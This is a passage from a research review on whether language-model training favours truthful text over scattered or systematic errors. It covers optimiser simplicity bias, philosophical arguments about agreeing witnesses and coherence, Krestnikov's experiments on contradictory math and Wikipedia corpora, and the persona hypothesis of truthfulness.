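The argument from adding up gradients assumes that training takes larger steps where the summed gradient is larger. Plain gradient descent does this, but developers usually train language models with other algorithms. Adam and its variant AdamW have long been standard, and DeepSeek used a newer algorithm, Muon, for its V4 model. An update to a matrix of parameters is a sum of independent directions, some strong and some weak. Muon gives them all roughly the same strength, which speeds up training but removes much of the advantage of a direction that many examples share.

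Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show mathematically that gradient descent learns the features of a simple linear network one by one, strongest first, whereas a simplified form of Muon learns them all at the same speed. They then trained small networks to translate between seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairings, but the same simple rule linked all 49. The network trained with ordinary gradient descent learned the rule and handled the unseen pairings correctly, while the one trained with simplified Muon memorised the 14 pairings and failed on the rest. A two-layer transformer trained with full Muon also failed to generalise to new but related data.

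It would be worth knowing whether Muon also makes language models absorb more scattered errors, which these toy tasks can't settle.

Reducing simplicity bias can be useful, though. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that sharpness-aware minimisation, a compute-heavy optimiser that often gives better results on new data, has a weaker simplicity bias than gradient descent in a simplified transformer. To get a similar effect with less compute, the researchers used a small model to identify training examples whose loss stayed high, then gave those examples more weight when fine-tuning models of 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters with AdamW or Muon. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose by up to 18% in relative terms. The slowly learned examples were evidently worth learning, so slow learning isn't a reliable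 sign that a text is wrong.

The network's design matters too. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that the bias comes partly from the activation function, the simple operation that each unit applies to its input. They used an automated search to find new activation functions for more than 20 datasets. The search barely improved image classification, where the standard function already works well. For tables of data and for predicting numerical values, it found functions that let networks learn more complex patterns and make better predictions. Earlier work had found simplicity bias even in untrained networks, so gradient agreement can't be the only cause.

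### Simple, common or true?

The easiest pattern to learn can be misleading. Marty and colleagues mention a well-known example in which networks learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them. Text also contains such patterns, such as the rule that every fourth year is a leap year. The full rule is longer because it excludes 1900 and 2100 but keeps 2000. The short rule is wrong for only three years in every 400, so a model gains little from learning the exceptions unless those years appear often in its training data.

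A weaker simplicity bias helps with misleading patterns on some data and hurts on other data. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits, adding to each image a single pixel whose position gave away the label. They then tested the networks on images without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent did better than Muon because it learned the shape of the digit first. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned the pixel first and did worse.

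"Simplicity" may also be the wrong name for the bias. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks are biased towards patterns that are unusually common in their data, and that these patterns happen to be simple. Gradient agreement makes the two explanations hard to separate, since a regular pattern is one that many examples share. Galke and colleagues make a similar point about their languages. In a regular language the same parts of words recur, so the network gets more practice with each. Marty's experiment has the same ambiguity, because adding strips makes the cue more complex but also makes each strip rarer.

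Grammar is a clearer case. A model might learn a rule based on word order, such as one about the first verb in a sentence, or a rule based on sentence structure, such as one about the main verb. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) finds that the training data determines which rule a model favours. It also reports that models learn the structural rule after the word-order rule, and that some training runs never settle on the structural rule reliably. It raises these points against the argument, made by some researchers, that language models favour the structural rule because it is simpler.

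Which pattern a network learns first depends on how strongly each pattern shows up in the input, as well as on how many examples contain it. In the pixel experiment, every training image contained both the digit and the pixel, and changing only the pixel's brightness changed which one the network learned first.

Both explanations imply that scattered errors from unreliable sources are harder to learn, but they differ on popular misconceptions. If gradient descent favors simple patterns, a complicated misconception should be harder to learn than a simple truth that appears equally often, whereas if it favors frequent ones, the two should be equally easy.

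## Why might true statements be easier to predict than false ones?

If gradient descent favours regular text, it favours truth only to the extent that true statements are more regular than false ones. According to an old argument, they are, because people who report the facts correctly agree, since they are describing the same world, while people who are mistaken usually go wrong in different ways. Facts are also connected, so one true statement often helps to predict another. Philosophers have studied this argument mostly through the example of witnesses and have worked out when it fails.

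### Witnesses who agree

The philosopher C. I. Lewis made the argument in 1946 about "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story", in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Each report may be weak evidence, and the story may be unlikely. But a false witness has many stories to choose from, so two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. Lewis compares such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large collection several times in a row.

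Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers. Each witness is right 40% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the nine wrong answers, giving each a probability of about 0.067. A single report is therefore true with a probability of 0.4. Two independent witnesses both give the right answer with a probability of 0.4², or 0.16, and both give the same wrong answer with a probability of 9 × 0.067², or 0.04. If they agree, the probability that they are right is

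$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.04}=0.8.$$

A third independent report that agrees raises it to 0.96.

In the same example, true reports become easier to predict than false ones as reports accumulate. Before any witness reports, the best prediction gives each of the ten answers a probability of 0.1, so encoding a report takes 3.3 bits. After one report, the best prediction for the next witness gives the same answer a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.089. A true second report then takes 3.0 bits on average and a false one 3.4. After hundreds of reports the right answer stands out, and a true report takes 1.3 bits while a false one takes 3.9. This gap appears without anyone labeling the reports. It comes from mass splitting, because the right answer gets a probability of only 0.4 but the remaining 0.6 is split among nine wrong answers.

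### Independence and reliability

The calculation assumes that the witnesses are independent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argues that the relevant kind is conditional independence. Once we know whether the reported fact is true, one witness's report gives us no further information about what the other will report. In the example, the reports are still correlated, because one witness giving an answer doubles the chance that the next will give it, but this correlation has to come entirely from the fact itself.

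Small changes to the example make a large difference:

| Reports that agree | Probability that they are true |
|---|---|
| One report | 0.40 |
| Two independent reports | 0.80 |
| Two reports, the second copied from the first | 0.40 |
| Two reports, where the second witness copies half the time | 0.47 |
| Two reports, where all mistaken witnesses share one error | 0.31 |
| Two independent reports from witnesses who guess at random | 0.10 |

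A copied report adds no evidence if the copier would have repeated the original whether it was true or false. A selective copier can add evidence. Suppose 40% of reports are true, and an editor reprints, unchanged, 90% of the true ones and 45% of the false ones. A reprinted report then has a 57% chance of being true. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, likewise rejects the general principle that opinions add nothing unless they are independent.

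Witnesses may also not be independent even if they have never met. If each witness is right with probability 0.40, and everyone who is mistaken learned the same wrong answer from one schoolbook, two witnesses are both right with probability 0.16 and both wrong in the same way with probability 0.36. When they agree, the probability that their answer is true falls from 0.40 to 0.31, and a third agreeing report lowers it to 0.23.

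The other condition is that the witnesses are somewhat reliable to begin with. Lewis thought so, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough, since truth-telling would eventually be the only explanation for the agreement. Olsson proves that Lewis was right if independence means conditional independence. If each report is worthless on its own, their agreement is worthless too, as with the witnesses who guess at random. Witnesses who also agree on incidental details may be an exception, since *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2014) shows that proofs of this kind don't apply to that case.

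### Facts that imply one another

The argument also applies when witnesses describe different things instead of answering the same question. If one witness says John was at the scene of a robbery, another says he owns a gun, and a third says he deposited a large sum the next day, each statement makes the others more likely.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, describes facts as nodes in a web of causes and effects. A geologist could tell that a pebble didn't come from the beach where someone claims to have found it, perhaps because it is the wrong kind of rock or isn't worn enough. A liar would have to know all such connections in advance. In another example, a man invents a business trip, then a confidential client to avoid questions about it, and then an absent boss when someone offers to call and say thank you. Each lie requires another to keep the story consistent,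 but someone giving an honest account doesn't have to invent anything.

Yudkowsky concedes that plenty of lies are never found out. One commenter on his essay pointed out that most lies survive because nobody bothers to check. Another thought he had overstated how much can be inferred from a pebble, because gravity affects its internal structure so little that much the same pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity. People write about many consequences of some facts and almost none of others.

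Fiction is a more serious problem for the argument. Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. A novelist can leave out the coincidences and loose ends that an honest reporter has to include.

Statements can also support one another even when together they make little sense. Olsson imagines a town where only students like parties, only people in their eighties watch birds, and hardly anyone is both a student and in their eighties. Four reports respectively describe a murder suspect as a student, a party-goer, an octogenarian and a birdwatcher. Each is more probable given the other three, which satisfies Lewis's definition of coherence, but the first two almost contradict the last two. Similarly, a collection of texts can contain two rival accounts, with each statement easy to predict from others in the same account.

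### No measure of coherence guarantees truth

Philosophers have proposed several scores for how well a set of statements fits together. Such a score would be useful if a higher score always meant a higher probability of truth. One, the overlap measure, divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. If two witnesses both say that Steve committed a crime, the overlap measure gives their statements a score of 1. It gives the same score if both say "Steve, Martin or David" did it, whereas Shogenji's measure gives the more specific pair a higher score.

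Two proofs show that no such measure can do the job in general, even when the sources are independent, partly reliable and equally reliable across the sets being compared. In the proof by Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, each source reports one statement. Let $a_i$ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly $i$ of the $n$ statements are false. Let $r$ be the sources' reliability, defined as 1 minus the ratio of how often a source makes its report when it is false to how often it does so when it is true. Then

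$$P(\text{all true}\mid\text{reports})=\frac{a_0}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}a_i(1-r)^i}.$$

They compare two sets of three statements that are equally probable beforehand:

| | Prior probability that 0, 1, 2 or 3 are false | All true, if $r=0.9$ | All true, if $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

With reliable sources, the main risk is that a single report is false, which is more likely in the first set. With less reliable sources, two false reports become a serious possibility, and the second set is less likely to be true. A coherence score depends only on the statements, not on who reported them, so whichever set it ranks higher will be less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

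Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, objects that a measure could escape this by scoring the two sets as equal. His own proof uses two witnesses who say exactly the same thing. Each is either perfectly reliable, with a probability of $r$, or guesses, and a guesser makes the claim with a probability equal to the claim's prior probability, $h$. If both make the claim, its probability becomes

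$$\frac{(h+r(1-h))^2}{h+r^2(1-h)}.$$

With ten equally likely suspects, "Steve did it" has a prior of 0.1 and "Steve, Martin or David did it" has a prior of 0.3. If $r$ is 0.5, agreement between two witnesses raises the probability of the specific claim to 0.93 and of the vague one to 0.89. If $r$ is 0.1, the specific claim reaches only 0.33 and the vague one 0.45. Any measure that scores one pair of witnesses above the other will therefore be wrong for some value of $r$. The overlap measure avoids this by giving every case of full agreement the same score, so it can't distinguish between the two pairs.

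Defenders of coherence have several replies. Bovens and Hartmann themselves suspect that the weakest assumption is that any two sets can be ranked, because it may make no sense to call one complicated set more coherent than another. Schupbach presents a "possibility result", in which greater coherence does imply a higher probability of truth if enough other things stay fixed, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that fixing more things risks making the claim true by definition. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) re-examines the question using a model in which statements support one another by explaining one another. Olsson doubts that such a change would help, because the contents of a set of reports still do not determine its probability of truth.

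The most important reply for language models comes from Staffan Angere's computer simulations. According to the encyclopedia, nearly all the established measures are right in most comparisons, but none is right in all of them. A learning system could benefit from this tendency even though it isn't guaranteed to hold in every case. Neither proof makes agreement worthless, since in both models an agreeing report from an independent and partly reliable witness still raises the probability of the claim.

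Agreement between witnesses can also be evidence that they are reliable. In Olsson's model with $r=0.5$, one report that Steve did it leaves the probability that the witness is reliable at 0.5, but a second witness who agrees raises it to 0.85. If they agree only on the vaguer claim, it rises to 0.68. A reader could use this to decide whom to believe on other questions. However, the encyclopedia also describes a proof by Stefan Schubert that no coherence measure tracks the reliability of sources in every case.

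### From witnesses to training data

These results concern an ideal reasoner who knows how the witnesses arrived at their reports. A careful reader who learns that a thousand articles rewrite the same press release will treat them as one report, but the cross-entropy loss counts every prediction in every article. Filters that remove duplicate pages can easily miss rewritten ones.

If true and false reports are equally likely to be copied, copying doesn't change the average share of true reports, but it makes the outcome for each question much less certain. Among a hundred independent witnesses like those in the first example, about 40 give the right answer and about 7 give each wrong one, so the right answer is almost certain to be the most common. If all hundred documents descend from one original report, there is a 60% chance that they all give the same wrong answer, which makes the falsehood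 perfectly predictable.

A shared ideology works more like the schoolbook. Its followers may write independently and in good faith, yet make the same mistakes. In the witness example, if all mistaken writers share one error, that error makes up 60% of the reports and takes 0.7 bits to encode, while the truth takes 1.3. The error becomes easier to predict than the truth once more than two-thirds of the mistaken writers share it. An ideology also links errors on different subjects, so one false claim in a document may help a model predict the next.

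Deliberate coordination is even worse, because people can remove contradictions before they publish. Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth by making their stories agree. But that agreement would still make the stories easier to predict for a model trained on them.

Even when writers don't copy each other or coordinate, an error that follows a simple rule can be easier to predict than the truth, as with the short leap-year rule. If some writers assume that a country's capital is always its largest city, a model can predict their mistakes, such as Toronto for Canada and Istanbul for Turkey, from a list of city populations. It has to learn the correct answers, Ottawa and Ankara, one by one.

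The connections between facts partly offset the popularity of some errors. Ottawa appears in texts about Canada's parliament, supreme court and foreign embassies, so a model that has learned it is the capital can predict all of them better. The belief that Toronto is the capital helps only with texts that make that mistake. A fact that few other texts depend on, such as a minor poet's year of birth, has much less of this advantage over a popular error.

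## When training texts contradict each other, does the correct answer win?

If gradient descent favours patterns that many texts share, correct answers that follow a rule should have an advantage over random errors, but not over errors that follow a false rule. Krestnikov tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The first version of the paper reported a strong preference for correct answers whenever the errors were random. The latest version, which includes experiments from August 2026, uses a better measure, finds a much smaller preference and withdraws some of the original claims.

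### The contradictory corpora

A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Every problem appears twice in the main training corpus, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands this to 6x + 15 − 4x, then simplifies the expression to 2x + 15.

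Krestnikov made two versions of the corpus. In the version with random errors, each wrong solution has an arbitrary mistake in one step, such as 2x + 11 in the last line. In the version with coherent errors, all wrong solutions to the same type of problem follow one false rule. For brackets, the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives a final answer of 2x + 5.

Correct and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike, so a model that matched frequencies would give each kind half the probability. In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, with an even chance of a correct or wrong solution, so the contradiction is between different problems of the same type.

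The main models had 3.5, 12, 26 or 86 million parameters and resembled GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in design. Later runs went up to 3.08 billion parameters and mostly used the newer design of the open model Qwen3. Almost all the models were trained only on this mathematics, so they couldn't have learned the correct rules anywhere else.

### Winning every pair with half the probability

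Krestnikov's original measure was pair accuracy, the share of problems for which the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. A model that gave both the same probability would score about 50%, so a score of 85% looks like a strong preference for the truth.

That reading is unreliable when probability mass is split among different wrong answers. In the example of twenty documents with ten different wrong answers, the ideal model only copies the proportions in the documents, yet pair accuracy is 100% because A is more probable than each wrong answer. If A had a probability of 0.1 and each wrong answer had 0.09, pair accuracy would still be 100%, even though the wrong answers together would have 90% of the probability.

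The latest version of the paper therefore adds up the errors. Krestnikov wrote the program that makes the mistakes, so it was possible to list every wrong solution the program could have produced for a problem and compute

$$\text{summed share}=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{p(\text{correct})+\sum_{e}p(e)},$$

where $e$ runs over all of those wrong solutions. In the twenty-document example, the ideal model has a summed share of 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, and the model that gives A only 0.1 has a share of 10%. Frequency matching gives 50% whether the model has memorised the particular error that came with a problem or spreads the same probability over all the errors that might have. Only a share above 50% shows that the correct answer has gained something beyond its frequency.

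When a problem has just one possible wrong answer, there is nothing to split, and 50% is the neutral value on both measures.

### Random errors

The two measures disagree badly when the errors are random:

| Parameters | Pairs won by the correct answer, main corpus | Summed share, main corpus | Summed share, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
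| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answer wins 87.4% of pairs but has only 59.0% of the probability. Correct solutions made up exactly half of the data, so this is still 9 points above what frequency matching would give, but pair accuracy is 37 points above 50%. The mismatch is more extreme in the smallest model, where the correct answer wins most pairs with less than a fifth of the probability.

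A small model's share can fall below 50% even if it doesn't prefer errors, because a model that can't do the algebra will put some probability on wrong solutions anyway. To see how large this effect could be, Krestnikov trained models on a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, where the share should be 100%. It was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million. Lack of skill can only push the share down, so it can't have produced the 59%, but it does make the low figures for the smallest models weak evidence of preference.

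The second corpus shows an excess from 12 million parameters upwards, but the main corpus doesn't show one across that whole range. Krestnikov treats the effect as established only at 86 million parameters, where both corpora show it.

The excess doesn't disappear when correct solutions are in the minority. In another test with 86 million parameters, each problem came with one correct solution and one, two or four random errors:

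| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share under frequency matching | Measured share | Pairs won by the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 76.3% |

As errors are added, the preference for the correct answer weakens when measured by pair accuracy, but its excess in summed share grows from 6 points to 16. Some of that growth comes from length, since longer solutions tend to get lower probabilities. When the correct and wrong solutions to a problem are equally long, the excess grows less, from 7 points to 11. There were only two training runs per condition, but the correct answer got more than its proportion in each condition.

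### Larger models and new problems

The models in these tests made many passes through a small corpus, and for the main corpus Krestnikov measured the share on problems from the training data. Real pretraining is closer to a single pass. In a further series, each model trained for the equivalent of 0.44 passes through 500,000 texts and was tested on about 2,500 problems it had never seen.

Here the correct answer had a share of 45.5% at 86 million parameters and 48.5% at 202 million. The new problems were evidently hard for the 86-million-parameter model, which gave the correct solutions a share of only 91% even when its training data contained no errors. It is hard to attribute the preference to scale alone, because results differed between models of similar size. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters reached 51.2% (52.3% in one run and 50.1% in the other), while a Qwen3-style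 model with 418 million reached 56.8%. A second Qwen3-style model, with 474 million parameters, reached 54.9%. Further runs at 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters also produced shares above 50%.

All of these shares come from problems whose correct and wrong solutions have equal length. Without that restriction, the share for the 474-million-parameter model was 49.6%, which is no preference. The restriction is reasonable, because length affects probability for reasons unrelated to truth. But the 59% at 86 million parameters doesn't depend on it in the same way, so the result on new problems is more fragile.

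### One false rule

The correct answer usually had no advantage over a single false rule. The correct answer's share on the second corpus was between 47.3% and 50.1%, depending on model size. In the series with new problems, the share stayed within about two and a half percentage points of 50% at every size from 3.5 to 474 million parameters. The values slightly below 50% are probably another effect of length, since false rules that drop a term produce shorter solutions.

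If correct and false answers are equally easy to learn, frequency should decide between them. It did, in 3.5-million-parameter models trained on the second corpus:

| Share of the data that follows the false rule | Pairs won by the false rule |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

Pair accuracy counts how often a rule wins and ignores by how much, so a rule with 60% of the data can win 72% of the pairs without the model exaggerating the majority view. If the false rule had 60% of the data, a model that matched frequencies perfectly would give it a probability of 0.6 on every problem, and it would win every pair. The measured figures are lower because a small model's probabilities vary from problem to problem.

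The comparison between random and coherent errors had a possible flaw, because a false rule changes about three steps in each solution, while an ordinary random error changes one. Krestnikov therefore made random errors that changed as many steps as the false rule did. The correct answer still won 74.5% of pairs against these errors, compared with 79.5% against one-step errors and 47.2% against the false rule, so the number of changed steps evidently matters little. However, this control used only pair accuracy, so mass splitting could account for most of the remaining difference.

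### What the latest version withdraws

In one experiment in the first version, the program picked one of $N$ false rules at random for each wrong solution. In models with 3.5 million parameters, the correct answer won 47% of pairs against one rule, 78% against two and 88% against ten. Krestnikov explained the jump through description length. A single false rule is as short to state as the true one, but with two or more, a learner must also record which rule goes with which problem. This adds $\log_2 N$ bits per problem to the description of the false system, so the correct answer wins more often.

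Frequency matching predicts the same jump. With one false rule, the ideal model gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.5 to the false one. With two, it gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.25 to each false one, so the correct answer now wins every pairwise comparison without gaining probability. The summed share also shows no gain from adding false rules. It was 47.9% with one, 47.8% with two, 41.8% with three, 41.9% with five and 38.7% with ten. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that competing false rules restore the preference for truth.

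A related, more general claim was that the preference for correct answers grows with the description length of the errors. To test this, Krestnikov built four corpora in which the false system takes progressively longer to state. If the claim were right, the correct answer's share should have risen from each corpus to the next, but at 86 million parameters it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. The share does rise, from 55.6% to 71.8%, if we compare the correct answer only with the one wrong answer that the corpus used for each problem, but that comparison repeats the earlier mistake.

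The first version also reported a correlation of 0.68 between pair accuracy and how much better gzip, a compression program, shrank the correct solutions than the wrong ones. Four of the nine data points came from corpora with several false rules, where adding rules makes the wrong solutions more varied and also splits the probability among them. Using the summed share for the single-rule and multi-rule corpora turns the correlation negative (−0.90), but five points are too few to establish a reversal.

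The ladder's first rung is an anomaly. It has a single false rule, so there is no splitting, and in every other single-rule corpus in the paper the correct answer got a share of about 50%. Here it got 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 63.0% at 12 million, 57.5% at 26 million and 55.6% at 86 million. This rule may be harder for a network to carry out than the others, with the difficulty shrinking in larger networks, which would fit the decline. But the experiment wasn't designed to test that, and Krestnikov records the exception without explaining it.

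The paper still reports two other results but no longer interprets them the same way. One is the pair accuracy when random errors outnumber correct solutions nine to one. The first version reported 67% and presented it as proof that a preference for truth can overcome frequency. The latest version reports 59.9% and doesn't present it as evidence of a preference.

The other result concerns problems with a built-in check, where a false rule leads to an inconsistency. The correct answer won 71% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters but only 61% at 86 million, and the first version suggested that larger models absorb coherent falsehoods more easily. But on the main corpus, the gap between pair accuracy and summed share shrinks from 53 points to 28 as models grow. That shrinkage alone could produce the decline, so there is no support for the first version's suggestion.

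### Errors the model can predict

If the length of the false system doesn't matter, perhaps the predictability of its answers does. A further experiment varied how hard the false answers were to predict. Each was the true product of two numbers plus an offset from a fixed table of ten, chosen by a selector that depended on the problem's digits. A model can learn a selector that depends on one digit and predict the false answer to a new problem, but a selector that depends on two or three digits is much harder to learn.

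In the larger models, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% with random errors to about 43% with the one-digit selector. Making the errors predictable therefore pushed that share below the correct answer's frequency in the training texts.

However, the correct answer was still roughly twice as probable as the false answer the selector pointed to. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer had between 64% and 72% of the two answers' combined probability. For comparison, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5. If it hasn't learned the selector at all, it spreads the other 0.5 evenly over ten false answers, and the correct answer's share is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If it has learned the selector perfectly, it puts the other 0.5 on the chosen false answer, and the share is 50%. The models had therefore learned a good deal about the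 selector, but they still put some probability on false answers that the corpus would not have used for that problem.

A share of 43% may therefore mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer but not convinced of the false one. The problems in this corpus also differed from those in the corpus with random errors, so they may have been harder. With two- and three-digit selectors, which the models learned less well, the share rose back to about 50%. This fits the idea that models favor the correct answer less when the errors are predictable, but Krestnikov does not treat it as proof.

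Another condition suggests that errors that follow a rule act like random errors when the model can't learn the rule. The program chose each false answer with a hash, a fixed calculation that scrambles the numbers in the problem so thoroughly that the model couldn't reproduce it for new problems. The share at 474 million parameters was 49.1%, compared with 49.6% for truly random errors on the same measure.

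### What the models write

The measures so far use the probabilities that models assign to given solutions. Krestnikov also had models use greedy decoding to write their own solutions to 500 problems, and checked the answers with algebra software.

| Parameters | Correct after training with random errors | Correct after training with one false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 30.5% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 46.7% | 31.7% |
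| 26 million | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 52.8% | 35.6% |

Below 86 million parameters, this is the only result on the main corpus that clearly separates random errors from coherent ones. But it doesn't require a preference for truth. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data and decodes greedily would also show a gap, because the correct answer is much more common than any one scattered error but only as common as the answer from a single false rule. The observed gap is smaller than it would be for an ideal model.

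Whatever causes the gap, users see fewer wrong answers when the errors in the training data are random than when they follow a false rule. The benefit depended on the type of problem. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors got 79.5% of differentiation problems and 70.4% of factoring problems right, compared with 56.5% and 38.3% for models trained with a false rule. Neither kind of training helped with multi-step arithmetic, where the models trained with random errors got every problem wrong.

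### The Wikipedia test

Mathematics has unusually clear rules, so Krestnikov repeated the comparison on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, with models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters. Half of the training paragraphs kept their original names. In the others, a program replaced each name with one of the same type. To make coherent errors, it always replaced a given name with the same one, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". To make random errors, it drew a new replacement each time, which could put a Japanese city into a paragraph about French history.

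The models favored the original paragraph over the coherent substitution in 46–49% of pairs, so they had no preference for the real names and, if anything, leaned slightly toward the substituted ones. This result is easy to interpret because each paragraph has only one false version.

The original paragraph was more probable than a version with random substitutions in 70–71% of pairs. This result doesn't show whether the true paragraph got more than half of the probability, although the paper's first version presented it as evidence that the preference for truth extends to natural text. A paragraph has an enormous number of possible false versions, and each gets a tiny part of the probability. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data exactly would therefore score close to 100%, above the 71% observed.

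One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the alternatives, so the latest version includes paragraphs with just one name, for which a full list is possible. These had an average of 2,764 false names per paragraph. This measure failed too, because small models have learned too little about the world to pick one name out of thousands. Even models trained only on unaltered paragraphs gave the real name between 1.7% and 5.6% of the total probability, when the ideal value was close to 100%. The similar figures for models trained on random substitutions are therefore not evidence of a preference either way. For natural text, we have reasonable evidence that a consistent substitution does as well as the truth, but no usable evidence about scattered errors.

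A test on ordinary web text with 8% contradictory mathematics mixed in has a similar weakness. The first version of the paper reported that the correct answer won about 77% of pairs against random errors and 47% against a false rule. The latest version treats these figures as descriptive because they rely on pair accuracy.

### Related experiments

The closest independent comparison is *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, in which Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend the chess work of Zhang and colleagues. They generated a network of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of it and had random false beliefs about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts who were right only 20% of the time, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but stayed close to 20% when it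 sampled answers in proportion to their probability.

Accuracy under such sampling equals the average probability of the correct answer, so this experiment measures nearly the same thing as the summed share. Correct statements made up about a fifth of the data and got about a fifth of the probability. In the mathematics corpus with four errors per correct solution, correct solutions also made up a fifth of the data but got 36%. One plausible reason is that correct mathematical answers follow rules, so learning one helps with the others, whereas a correct fact about a fictional person is as arbitrary as a false one. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in other ways, such as GPT-2's earlier pretraining. If it is right, training favors answers that follow a rule, and true facts that don't follow one get no such advantage.

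Majority voting can't remove misconceptions that most people share, but Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose one writer is right about law 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If both make equally many statements about law, half are correct. If each writes about law in proportion to their accuracy, as in the strongest version of the experiment, 82% are correct. The model then needs no preference for good sources, because the better source supplied more of the text.

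Other work on noisy training data mostly agrees that scattered errors do less harm, but it measures only the accuracy of the final answers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that models trained on sums tolerated random wrong answers but did worse when the wrong answers came from an earlier model's systematic mistakes, even at similar overall accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) found that fine-tuned models coped well with errors confined to single steps of a worked solution, but that errors that carried over into later steps did much more harm. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that corrupting 5–20% of the reasoning steps in the training data barely affected a 4-billion-parameter model.

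A model that only matched how often each answer appears in its training texts could also answer correctly despite scattered errors in those texts, when it gives its most probable answer. So none of these three results shows that correct answers gained probability beyond their frequency in those texts.

Experiments with invented biographies avoid mass splitting by giving each person two conflicting versions. *Formality is Favored* (2024) varied the style of the two versions and, according to Krestnikov, found that models favour the more formal and better-written one. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studied how a network stores contradictory facts, using 1,000 people whose biographies conflict over their university or employer and another 1,000 whose biographies don't conflict. But neither version of an invented biography is true, and neither follows a rule that the other lacks. These designs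 are therefore better suited to finding which features lead a model to favour a text than to testing whether truth has an advantage of its own.

### What remains unresolved

No other group seems to have repeated the summed-share measurement, and the size of the effect depends on details such as model design. At around 415 million parameters, the Qwen3 design shows a preference on new problems and the GPT-2 design may not. Nobody knows which difference between them is responsible. The largest models have billions of parameters, but they trained on less than half of a narrow synthetic mathematics dataset.

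The cause is also uncertain. Krestnikov now offers compression only as an interpretation of the contrast between random errors and a single false rule. Gradient agreement would also explain that contrast, and, if each rule still appears often enough for the network to learn it, why ten false rules do no worse than one. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring the gradients during training, or building false rules that are equally long to state but differ in how much training on one example helps the network predict the others.

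## Do truthful sources form a persona that a model can learn?

In Krestnikov's mathematics corpora, correct and wrong solutions look alike, so a solution's style doesn't help a model predict whether it is correct. Style is more informative in ordinary text. A health agency and a conspiracy site, for example, differ in tone, layout and vocabulary as well as in their claims about vaccines. If reliable writers resemble one another, a model could learn what they have in common and predict what they would say on subjects where its training data doesn't include them.

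Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call this the persona hypothesis. They treat text as the product of two steps, in which a persona produces agents and each agent produces text:

$$\theta_{\text{agent}}\sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot\mid\lambda_{\text{persona}}),\qquad x\sim p_{\text{text}}(\cdot\mid\theta_{\text{agent}}).$$

An agent is what earlier sections called a source. $\theta$ stands for one source's beliefs and style, $\lambda$ for the persona that source belongs to, and $x$ for the text. "Truthful" means consistent with what most experts agree on. The hypothesis covers falsehoods that appear in the training text, such as conspiracy theories, but not ones that a model makes up.

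No source is right about everything. A medical journal may be reliable on vaccines but not cover tax law, so a model with a general notion of truthfulness needs a way to connect sources that are right about different subjects. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a model can connect them through shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. On their account, the model infers the persona from the context, represents it in its activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) and continues the text to match. They add that this can work for truthfulness only if truthful sources share such features.

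### Inferring the author

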